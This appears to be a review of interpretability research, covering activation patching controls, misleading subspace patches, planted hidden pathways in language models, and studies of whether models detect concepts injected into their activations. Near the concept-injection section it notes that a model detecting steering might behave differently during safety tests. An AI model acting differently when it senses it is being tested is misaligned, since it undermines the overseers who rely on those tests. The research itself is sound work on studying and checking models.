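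With noise, the effect of restoring groups of five MLP layers in GPT-2 XL peaked clearly around layer 16, which earlier researchers had taken as a sign of where the model recalls facts. With token replacement, the peak was two to five times lower and hardly stood out.

The noise result isn't necessarily an artefact. Zhang and Nanda found a stronger concentration with token replacement on some arithmetic tasks. The two methods also remove different information. "Eiffel Tower" and "Colosseum" are both landmarks, so replacing one with the other doesn't affect a component that only recognises landmarks, and restoring that component has no effect. Noise may destroy this shared information too, and restoring it would then help.

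### Finding the heads that choose a name

A second task gives better evidence that noise disrupts the model. In a sentence such as "After Mary and John sat down, John passed the salt to", the correct next word is "Mary". Earlier work traced GPT-2 small's ability to complete such sentences to a set of attention heads, the units that move information between tokens. Name-mover heads copy the name they attend to, and S-inhibition heads make them attend less to the repeated name.

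Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John" either by replacing the token or by adding noise. When they measured effects by the probability of the right name, token replacement detected one of the three name movers and three of the four S-inhibition heads, while noise detected no name movers and two S-inhibition heads. Noise also made a first-layer head that normally helps with the task look harmful.

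On clean prompts, the name movers gave the right name an average attention of 0.58. With token replacement, the pattern was the same but with the names swapped. With noise, the two names got 0.26 and 0.21. Zhang and Nanda interpret this as a broken mechanism, though a working mechanism might also divide its attention if it lacked information about which name was repeated. That explanation fits less well with the effect of restoring the S-inhibition heads, which was 1.04 with token replacement but only 0.49 with noise. The noise had probably damaged something else the name movers depend on.

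Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing tokens where possible and adding noise only where no matching tokens exist. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, used GPT-2 prompts that differed only in their names and recovered the known heads, one of which had an effect of 1.02 on its own. The choice of which tokens to replace also matters. When Zhang and Nanda changed the first mentions of both names instead of the later repetition of one, almost every method found all three name movers.

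### Patches that open a new path

Patching part of an activation can create an unusual state even if both prompts are ordinary. To patch along a unit vector v, a researcher takes the activation b from the current prompt and the activation a from another prompt, and computes

b_patched = b + (a·v − b·v) v

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) uses a tiny network to show how this can mislead. The network turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second value plus the third, which equals x. The third unit carries the signal. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is always zero, though changing it would change the output.

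The direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 combines the first two units. If we run the network on an input of 1 and patch in information from an input of 5 along v, the hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This makes v appear to be where the network stores its input, although the patch does not change the third unit. The difference in the first unit between the two inputs activates the second unit, which no ordinary input does.

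They found a similar case in GPT-2 small on the task with the two names. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it produces the desired answer. In one MLP layer, patching along the learned direction removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name, while patching the whole layer strengthened the preference by 8%. When they kept only the part of the direction that can affect the layer's output, the effect fell to 13.5%. In a similar check, the effect of a direction learned in the residual stream fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%. Values above 100% mean the preference reversed on average.

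MLP layers can have many hidden directions that don't affect later computation. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer has 3,072 hidden units but only 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the hidden dimensions have no effect on the output.

### Is it an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They regard such directions as facts about how a network represents information, and they see no reason why activations shouldn't vary along dimensions that later layers ignore.

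They also argue that the check rejects good explanations. In the tiny network, they applied it to the third unit, which obviously carries the signal. Keeping only the part of that unit's direction that can affect the output gave 1.8 instead of 5, an 80% smaller effect.

That figure depends on the length of the remaining part, which Wu and colleagues left reduced although the patching formula requires a unit vector. After rescaling, the third unit gives exactly 5 and passes, but the misleading direction also gives 5. The network has only one output, so all directions that affect it have the same useful part, and this check can't distinguish them. Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels in the tiny network are artificial, because rotating its hidden axes exchanges the roles of the two directions.

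The evidence from GPT-2 doesn't have this problem, but Wu and colleagues consider it weak. The learned MLP direction made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any structure. They point out that a preference can shrink by half without mattering, as when the right answer's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. But GPT-2 favoured the right name by about 33 to 1 on average, and removing 46.7% of the logit difference leaves odds of about 6 to 1.

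Wu and colleagues make a more persuasive argument about another experiment, on factual recall. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so the training may only have found a direction that produces one answer.

Makelov and colleagues' most direct evidence is that patching the learned direction had a large effect, while patching the whole layer didn't. They acknowledge that the layer might contain two real signals that normally cancel out, but they find this implausible. Either way, the direction can influence the answer, and the dispute is about whether the model ordinarily uses it.

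### When an unusual activation is harmless

Grant and colleagues distinguish harmless departures from a model's usual activations from those that activate dormant pathways, and argue that the harm depends on what the researcher claims. If an intervention works through a dormant pathway, the result may still show that the intervention controls the answer, but not how the model normally produces it.

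Adding the average difference between two classes can activate such a pathway. In one of their examples, a unit computes h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ and is active only when the result is positive, which never happens on natural activations of either class. Adding the class difference (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5) to the natural activation (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The unit's value becomes 0.5, and this alone makes the network predict the other class.

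Grant and colleagues trained patches with an added penalty for distance from natural activations that should represent the same thing. A small penalty reduced the distance without making the patches less successful. They warn that a smaller distance lowers the risk but doesn't rule out hidden pathways.

Liu and Chen (2026) support that warning in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before, but some interventions activated them. Liu and Chen then turned the pathways off to find out which successful interventions had depended on them.

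On a task of choosing "he" or "she", distance from the nearest natural activation identified these false successes with an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46, which is below chance. False successes therefore tended to lie closer to natural activations than genuine successes did. Liu and Chen suggest that triggering a planted pathway often took a smaller change in activations than changing the answer through the model's own mechanism. Mahalanobis distance gave inconsistent results.

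It worked better to look at later layers. They reran each intervention while holding later MLP units within the range they have on ordinary prompts with the same answer. Their score is

max(0, sign(D)(D − D′)) / typical |D|

where D is the logit difference after the intervention and D′ is its value with the units held in range. If D falls from 4 to 1 and the typical size is 3, the score is 1. AUROC was 0.82 to 1.00 when a planted pathway pushed individual units out of range. When every unit stayed in range and only their combination was unusual, it fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models.

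Training a patch made false successes more likely. On the pronoun task, 81% to 100% of distributed alignment search's successes came mainly through planted pathways that pushed units out of range. This supports Makelov and colleagues' concern that the search will exploit such pathways if they exist, but it doesn't show that they are common.

In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions scored above 1. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of the few successes on subject–verb agreement scored above 1 when Liu and Chen barred the search from using the direction that normally worked. The low rate elsewhere is reassuring only about false successes caused by units leaving their range. In the models with planted pathways, a threshold of 1 caught 80% to 94% of these, but at most 2.6% of false successes caused by unusual combinations.

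### Unrelated sentences as donors

A researcher can also check whether an effect requires the right donor, the prompt that supplies the replacement activation. Ma and Rui (2026) did this in *Where's the Plan?*, a study of how models plan rhymes. A model reads a line ending in "fright" and writes the next line. Ma and Rui replaced the activation at "fright" with one from a version of the line ending in "fear", and counted how often the new line rhymed with "fear". One such line ended in "appear".

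At the best layer, this patch produced the new rhyme 96% of the time in Gemma-3-27B and 90% in Qwen3-32B. The controls replaced the activation with zeros or with one from an unrelated sentence about warm weather and singing birds. The new rhyme then almost never appeared, and the upper end of the 95% confidence interval was at most 17% at any layer.

The 96% and 90% come from one pair of prompts and the control results from several, so they aren't strictly comparable. Qwen's best average over five pairs was 74%, still far above the controls. A general disturbance clearly doesn't produce the right rhyme, but this is a fairly easy test to pass, since a disrupted model is unlikely to rhyme with "fear" in particular. Using a line that ends in a third rhyme as the donor would be a stricter control, because that line is as natural as the real donor and should produce its own rhyme.

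The controls also cover only the last word, while the study's main finding concerns the line break that follows. Probes at the line break could decode the coming rhyme in large models from all three families tested, but patching the line break had a clear effect only in Gemma-3-27B, where the best layer produced the new rhyme 63% of the time. A different control supports the Gemma result. Patching five attention heads that carry information from the last word to the line break produced the new rhyme 57% of the time, while patching random sets of heads never did.

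### Matching the replacement to the question

| Question | Replacement | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Does this component carry the detail that differs between two prompts? | Its activation from a prompt with a matched token change | Other components still carry the old detail |
| Does the answer depend on anything specific to this prompt? | Its activations from many random prompts of the same kind | Some donors share the relevant detail |
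| Does the answer depend on how the component varies? | Its mean | No text may produce that value |
| Can the model work without this component? | Zero | A failure doesn't show what the component carried |
| Would any disturbance have this effect? | Zeros, an unrelated sentence or covariance-matched noise | A specific outcome may be unlikely after any disturbance |
| Is the information still available in a damaged input? | Retraining on damaged inputs | The result describes a new model |

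Setting a component's output to zero is the right ablation for someone who plans to delete the component permanently, because the model will then have to work in that state, but it is a poor way to find out what the component does.

Suppose zeroing a component ruins the model's answer, but inserting the component's activation from a similar prompt changes nothing. The component may carry information that both prompts share, or the model may be unable to handle zeros. Inserting an activation from a different kind of ordinary text can help separate these explanations, because the component does produce such values but they lack the shared information. If the model still answers correctly, the zeros were probably the problem.

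## Detecting injected concepts: content or anomaly

In concept injection, researchers deliberately make a model's activations unusual by adding a concept's steering vector, then ask the model whether it detects anything. Some models answer yes and name the concept. They may be reading the concept from their activations, or they may detect only that the activations are unusual and guess the concept. This matters for safety tests that use steering, because a model that detects the steering might behave differently.

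### The experiment on Claude

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Anthropic's Claude models could detect and identify concepts injected into their activations. To get a vector for "bread", Lindsey took the activation just before the model's reply to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activation for other words. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into it, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. The vector was injected from just before this question until the end of the reply.

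A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, named the concept correctly and stayed coherent. The order matters because steered models tend to talk about the concept, and a model could infer from its own words that someone had steered it. At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. It reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection, so its false-positive rate is probably below 3%.

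Lindsey also tested two simpler explanations. The first was that the vectors just made Claude say yes, but they didn't have that effect on unrelated questions it normally answers with no. The second was that a steered model might claim to detect a thought because that is the easiest way to bring up the concept. When Lindsey let Claude talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing, the detection rate was still 18%.

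### Three explanations and their predictions

Three explanations for why a model reports an injected concept remain in dispute. Injection may make the model more willing to say yes (yes-bias). The model may detect that its state is unusual without having information about the concept (anomaly detection). Or its report may depend on which concept the researcher injected (access to content).

| Control | Yes-bias | Anomaly detection | Access to content |
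|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated question with the answer "no" | More yes answers | No change | No change |
| Random vector of the same length | More yes answers | Detected | Rarely detected |
| Question about another model | Just as many yes answers | Few yes answers | Few yes answers |
| Wrong guesses | Default words | Default words | Related words |
| Concept word shown beforehand | Only naming improves | Mainly naming improves | Detection and naming improve together |
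| Obsession with a concept written into the prompt | Few yes answers | Reported as injection | Concept named, source possibly confused |
| Choosing the injected position | Chance | Above chance | Above chance |
| Choosing the concept from a list | Chance | Chance | Above chance |

These predictions assume the simplest version of each explanation. A yes-bias might affect only certain questions, and an anomaly detector might respond only to certain directions. More than one explanation may also be true of the same model.

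### Leading questions

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama-3.1-405B. They first tested for yes-bias with 20 unrelated questions. Of the questions Qwen normally answered with no, it said yes in more than 3% of steered trials only when asked whether it had a special interest in fruits (22.7%).

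Questions phrased like the injection prompt did draw false yes answers from the steered model. The researchers told Qwen that in half the trials they would give it the sensation of having hands, then asked whether it had hands it could feel. At one layer and strength, the steered model said yes 29% of the time. When they asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind, it said yes in 16% of trials. It said yes to the real question more often, in 30% to 60% of trials, but part of that may come from a steered model accepting whatever the prompt suggests. Unrelated questions can't reveal this bias because they don't suggest that anything has happened.

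Lederman and Mahowald also showed the steered models a transcript of a researcher questioning another model, and asked whether that model had received an injection. At many layers, the steered models answered yes about as often as when asked about themselves. At other layers they answered yes more often about themselves, which Lederman and Mahowald had once taken as evidence of direct access to internal states. But the transcript made the prompt much longer, and when Qwen was asked about itself in an equally long prompt, its yes rate at early layers was just as low as for the other model. With a short question about another model, the gap shrank but often remained. Lederman and Mahowald are now less confident in their earlier interpretation.

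### Random vectors of the same length

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) used a stricter protocol on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They steered the model only while it processed the first part of a conversation and stopped before asking about the injection, so any effect on the answer had to come from what the model had stored earlier. They measured the probability of "yes" instead of sampling replies.

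Across 16 prompts, nine concepts and ten versions of each vector, concept injection raised this probability by an average of 21.1 percentage points, while norm-matched random vectors raised it by 0.24. But on one prompt, random vectors raised it by 10.9 points and concept vectors by 45.1. Given the overall average, random vectors must have lowered the probability by about half a point on average across the other 15 prompts. Rises and falls could cancel out in these averages, but on some prompts the probability was below 1% before injection, so it had almost no room to fall.

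In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked models to locate an injected concept. They listed ten numbered words in a prompt and added a concept vector at one of them or at none. The model had to answer with the word's number or "none". A model that always guessed a number would be right in 10% of the trials with an injection.

| Model | Correct position, concept vector | Correct position, random vector | Any position named, random vector | Any position named, no injection |
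|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48.3% | 0.8% | 3.4% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.6% | 6.7% | 24.9% | 30.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.2% | 0.0% | 4.6% | 6.7% |

Random vectors didn't make the models report a position any more often than no injection. Replacing one of the ten words with the concept word also had little effect, so an out-of-place word doesn't explain the results. Zou and colleagues argue that a general anomaly detector would respond to any large enough disturbance, so the models must be responding to what the researchers injected. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also conclude that general disturbance can't explain their effect.

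Zou and colleagues' comparison favoured the concept vectors. They chose the layer and strength at which concept vectors worked best, then screened a large vocabulary and kept the 300 concepts that the models located most accurately. They didn't screen the random vectors. A fairer test would compare random vectors with randomly chosen concepts, or screen both the same way.

Both studies also used isotropic noise, which had less effect in GPT-2 than covariance-matched directions. A detector sensitive mainly to the directions in which activations vary most could ignore such noise and respond to concept vectors without distinguishing which concept they represent. Responding to concept vectors but not to isotropic noise therefore doesn't show that a detector identifies the concept.

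Some results support the possibility that the model detects an anomaly rather than a concept's meaning. Lindsey reversed the concept vectors, which gives directions with no obvious meaning. At a suitable strength, they were about as effective as the originals, and the words Claude named showed no pattern. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues tested differences between pairs of concept vectors in Gemma-3-27B. The difference and its reverse both triggered detection in 23.3% of pairs when both concepts were easy to detect on their own, but in only 3.2% when both were hard to detect. Detection therefore seems to depend partly on the axis of the disturbance, regardless of its direction along that axis.

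Claude also reported a thought in 9 of 100 trials with random vectors as long as a concept vector at strength 8, four times the strength used in most of Lindsey's experiments. Covariance-matched vectors would be a better test of the anomaly explanation, but none of these studies used them.

### Noise that models do notice

Models can detect some kinds of noise in their activations very well. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) showed four models two sentences, disturbed each model's activations on one of them, and asked which sentence they had disturbed. They either added Gaussian noise or used dropout, which sets random entries to zero and scales up the rest. All four models reached accuracy of about 80% or more, and the two Qwen models reached 100%.

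The noise might draw the model's answer towards the disturbed sentence, whatever the question. To check, Fornasiere and colleagues asked the models which sentence was about a certain topic, such as animals. A model that always picked the disturbed sentence would be right half the time. For each model, they found a range of strengths at which the model located the disturbance better than chance and still answered these questions with at least 95% accuracy. For Llama-3.1-8B, the range for Gaussian noise was very narrow, with standard deviations from 0.010 to 0.011.

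This is compatible with the near-zero results for random vectors because the noise was different. Fornasiere and colleagues disturbed every layer and every token of a sentence independently, while Zou and colleagues added one fixed direction to one token at one layer. The question also matters. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of calling a sentence disturbed without noise and a 2% chance with it. If asked whether it notices anything, the model will still almost always say no, but if it must choose between two sentences, even this small difference can lead it to the right one.

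Fornasiere and colleagues then disturbed a single sentence with either dropout or noise and asked models which had been used. Without examples, only Qwen3-32B showed signs of distinguishing the two. As the disturbances grew stronger, its accuracy rose from 96.2% to 99.2% for dropout and from 4.3% to 15.5% for noise. Its average accuracy across the two rose only from about 50% to 57%, because it was strongly biased toward answering "dropout".

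When the labels were the near-synonyms "masking" and "jitter", the model initially had little preference between them. At higher strengths, it chose "jitter" for up to 89.6% of the noise trials, and its accuracy on dropout also rose. The pattern disappeared with unrelated labels such as "rotation" and "permutation". Neither noise nor dropout represents a concept, so the model must have been detecting an anomaly, but it apparently also had some information about what kind it was.

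### Guessing "apple"

If models can read an injected concept, they should often name it correctly. In Lederman and Mahowald's experiment, Qwen reported an injection in up to 53.9% of coherent replies, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 13.9%. For Llama, the figures were 31.7% and 12.9%. Neither model reported a thought in trials without an injection, but Qwen had only 30 of these trials, so its true false-positive rate could be almost 10%.

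Qwen named a wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8% of those guesses were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. The other wrong guesses tended to be concrete, pleasant words. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect a disturbance without identifying its content and name default words instead.

The grading method weakens part of this evidence. Lederman and Mahowald argue that a model with access to content would make wrong guesses related to the injected concept. But they told the model grading the answers to accept anything in the same area of meaning, such as "cold" for "snow", so most related guesses were not counted as wrong. The large number of "apple" guesses is still hard to explain if the tested model could usually read the concept. A better test would score how close each guess was in meaning to the injected concept, and compare this with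 its closeness to concepts injected in other trials.

The researchers also tried to influence detection and naming separately. They replaced the model's "Ok" reply to the explanation of the experiment in the original prompt with the concept word, such as "Bread". At the layers with the largest gains, Qwen's detection rate rose by 11.4 percentage points and its naming rate by 17.7. In both models, naming improved more than detection at every layer. But the model can read the word in the text, so a larger gain in naming doesn't rule out that the model also gets some information from its activations.

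Stopping the injection before the reply gives more direct evidence. In Qwen, this barely changed detection, but when the injection was at layers 50 to 90, the model named the right concept much less often. Much of the correct naming at these layers therefore came from continued steering, which makes the concept word more likely in any reply. At layers 20 to 40, stopping the injection made no significant difference to naming, so whatever produced the right names there had already been stored while the model processed the prompt.

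The timing of the guesses fits the default-word explanation. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into Qwen's reply, regardless of the injection layer. Correct guesses came after about 15 words with injection at layer 20 and about 43 words at layer 35, as if the steering took time to overcome the default.

### Choosing the concept from a list

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found evidence that their model could access the content of an injected concept. They gave it a numbered list of nine concepts and asked which one they had injected, shuffling the list each time and removing the steering before asking. The model had to answer with a number, so a tendency to say the concept's name wouldn't help.

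The experiment measured the mutual information between the injected concept and the model's choice. This is zero if the choice is unrelated to the injection, and log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits, if the model is always right. Across 24 prompts, it ranged from 0.52 to 1.66 bits. At 1.66 bits, the answer is about as informative as narrowing nine possibilities down to three.

Mutual information measures any consistent association, including wrong ones. If "bread" always led the model to choose "music", that would count as information about bread. With the prompt that correctly described the injection and explained how a model might detect it, the mutual information was 1.05 bits. The model gave the right concept an average probability of about 30%, compared with 11% by chance. Most of that average came from "programming" (99.7%) and "truth" (95.6%), which the model also often chose when other concepts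 were injected. For "cats" and "bread", the probability of the right concept was below 1%.

These values come from a late layer, where the signal was strongest, not from the model's output. Information about the concept clearly reaches the part of the model that prepares the answer, which an anomaly signal without content can't explain. Lederman and Mahowald object that the effects of steering may persist without the model recognising them as an injection. For example, a lingering trace of "truth" could make that item on the list stand out. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limitation.

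The studies also disagree about whether detection and naming depend on the same ability. Prompts that made the 32-billion-parameter model better at detection also tended to make it better at naming the concept (r = 0.68). In two larger models, the correlations were only 0.23 and 0.19, and neither was significant. These weaker correlations are closer to Lederman and Mahowald's finding that detection and naming can change separately.

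### Labels that the input gives away

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for introspection. The report must depend on something that the input alone doesn't reveal, which they call privileged access. The model must also represent its own state as a state, instead of just reacting to it. They first applied the privileged access condition to studies in which models seem to predict their own activations.

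Ji-An and colleagues trained a probe to recognise ethical violations in short descriptions of actions. They sorted the descriptions into two groups by the probe's score, gave the model some examples with their group labels, and asked it to label new ones. The model did well, but it may have done so either by reading its own activations or by judging which actions were wrong.

Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethics labels before training the probe. The probe's direction then had no clear meaning, but each description's group still depended on the model's activations, unlike the labels in a control task. A model that could read any direction in its activations should still have succeeded, but Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always giving the more common label. This is evidence against models having general access to their activations, though a model might have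 access only to directions that it uses for something.

For other labels, the control was a layer-0 baseline, a probe trained only on the model's representation of the input before any layer has processed it. The probe has access to the words but not to anything the model computes from them. In another version of Ji-An and colleagues' experiment, the labels came from the main axis of variation in the activations. The baseline predicted these labels at least as well as the model did, so the task didn't require access to later activations.

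They reached the same conclusion about a study of conflicts between a model's knowledge and a false claim in its prompt. The labels showed how strongly each of two competing answers was present in the model's activations. A probe given only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", chose the correct one of three labels 50% to 57% of the time, compared with 42% to 54% for the models. The probes had about 450 different training examples and the models only 30, so the probes' higher accuracy means little. But the names alone contain enough information to match the models' performance.

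### An obsession written into the prompt

Concept injection passes the test of privileged access because the text is the same with and without the injection. Singh and colleagues argue that it still doesn't show what the model detects. In Lindsey's design, the model's activations are unusual in exactly the trials where someone has changed them, so a model that detects only unusual states would give the same answers as one that detects tampering.

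One control condition pushes the model towards a concept through text alone, using sentences such as "You are obsessed with" followed by the concept. When the only choices were "injection" and "no injection", Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often called these prompts injections. Gemma-3-27B called them injections in 48.5% of cases, but it detected only 10.9% of real injections. It made no false reports in ordinary trials.

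Next, they offered prompt manipulation as a third choice. The table shows Llama-3.1-70B's answers with one of two wordings of the question.

| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injection" | "Prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Wrote an obsession into the prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

Llama reported that something had happened in 78% of the injection trials, compared with 34% of ordinary trials, but its answers about the cause were almost evenly split. With the other wording, it chose "injection" too often overall and was no better at identifying the cause. Singh and colleagues conclude that the reports could come from a general sensitivity to irregularity.

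The obsession row doesn't fit a simple anomaly detector very well, because in 55% of those trials Llama answered that nothing had happened. The evidence was also plainly visible, so the model may have failed to choose "prompt manipulation" partly because it misunderstood the options.

The injection layer may also make the two conditions hard to tell apart. Singh and colleagues got their best results for Llama by injecting at layer 2 of 80, while Lindsey's injections worked best about two thirds of the way through Claude. An early injection passes through nearly all the layers that process the text, so its effects may resemble those of a changed prompt.

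In a result that seems to point the other way, Lindsey reported that Claude models could repeat a sentence accurately and also name a concept injected while they read it. They evidently didn't confuse the injected concept with the text. But a steered model tends to say the concept word when asked what it is thinking about, so naming the concept doesn't show that the models knew where it came from.

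### The circuit behind a report

Macar and colleagues searched Gemma-3-27B for the mechanism that produces the yes-or-no answer. They used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but rewrite an MLP's output as a sum of features computed from its input. They identified a set of gates among the features that push the model towards "No". Many gates are most active without an injection and become less active as an injection grows stronger, even when the injection points in the opposite direction.

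Resetting the gates to the values they have without an injection cut the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying gate values from injected trials into ordinary ones made the model report an injection in up to 25.1% of trials. The 200 features that most strongly promoted "Yes" had almost no effect on detection, which is evidence against a simple bias towards answering "Yes".

Earlier layers contain very many features that become more active as an injection gets stronger and make the gates less active. Macar and colleagues call them evidence carriers. Some are related to the injected concept, such as a feature for geological terms when the concept is granite, while others respond to interjections. Different concepts activate different carriers, but these carriers affect the same gates. The final yes or no therefore needn't contain any information about the concept, even if the features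 that produced the answer do.

Naming an injected concept seems to depend mostly on different parts of the model from detecting one. When the researchers supplied the beginning of a positive answer, Gemma named the concept correctly 57.7% of the time. Resetting the gates lowered this only to 46.2%, a much smaller drop than for detection. This supports Lederman and Mahowald's separation of detection and naming, though the two overlap somewhat.

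The circuit probably isn't dedicated to detecting injections. Many gates are active around negative answers in ordinary text, so they may serve a general tendency to say no. Training also affects how often the model reports what it detects. Before post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. After post-training, removing the direction associated with refusals raised the detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and the false positive rate from 0% to 7.3%. A model with a low detection rate may therefore have the signal but have learned to deny having thoughts.

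Zou and colleagues found a different circuit, made of attention heads. A group of 32 heads in the middle layers influences whether the model reports a position, and one or two later heads help determine which one. When they copied the middle-layer heads' outputs from an injection at one word and the later heads' outputs from an injection at another, the models named the second word in about 38% to 40% of trials and the first in 3% to 5%.

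Macar and colleagues found that no single attention head mattered much and that removing whole attention layers had little effect. This result may differ from Zou and colleagues' because the tasks differ. In Zou and colleagues' task, the injection affects one earlier word, so attention has to carry the information to the position where the model answers. In Lindsey's protocol, the injection continues through the reply, where the MLPs can detect it.

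### Detection and introspection

Part of the dispute is over what counts as introspection. Zou and colleagues count anomaly detection as introspection if the report depends on the model's internal state and not on its text. Singh and colleagues don't, because a simple rule that reports tampering whenever an activation vector is too long could detect injections without representing anything about the model's own processing. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues claim only that the model can report an injection and carries information about the injected content. Lindsey says the experiments give only indirect evidence that Claude represents its own states.

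Lindsey's success rate and the experiments with noise, positions and lists therefore test more than one claim. A model can locate a disturbance without identifying the concept that caused it, and even when it identifies the concept, it can fail to distinguish an injected concept from one that came from the prompt. To test that distinction directly, researchers could inject one concept while the prompt promotes another, then ask the model to choose from a shuffled list the concept that didn't come from the text.
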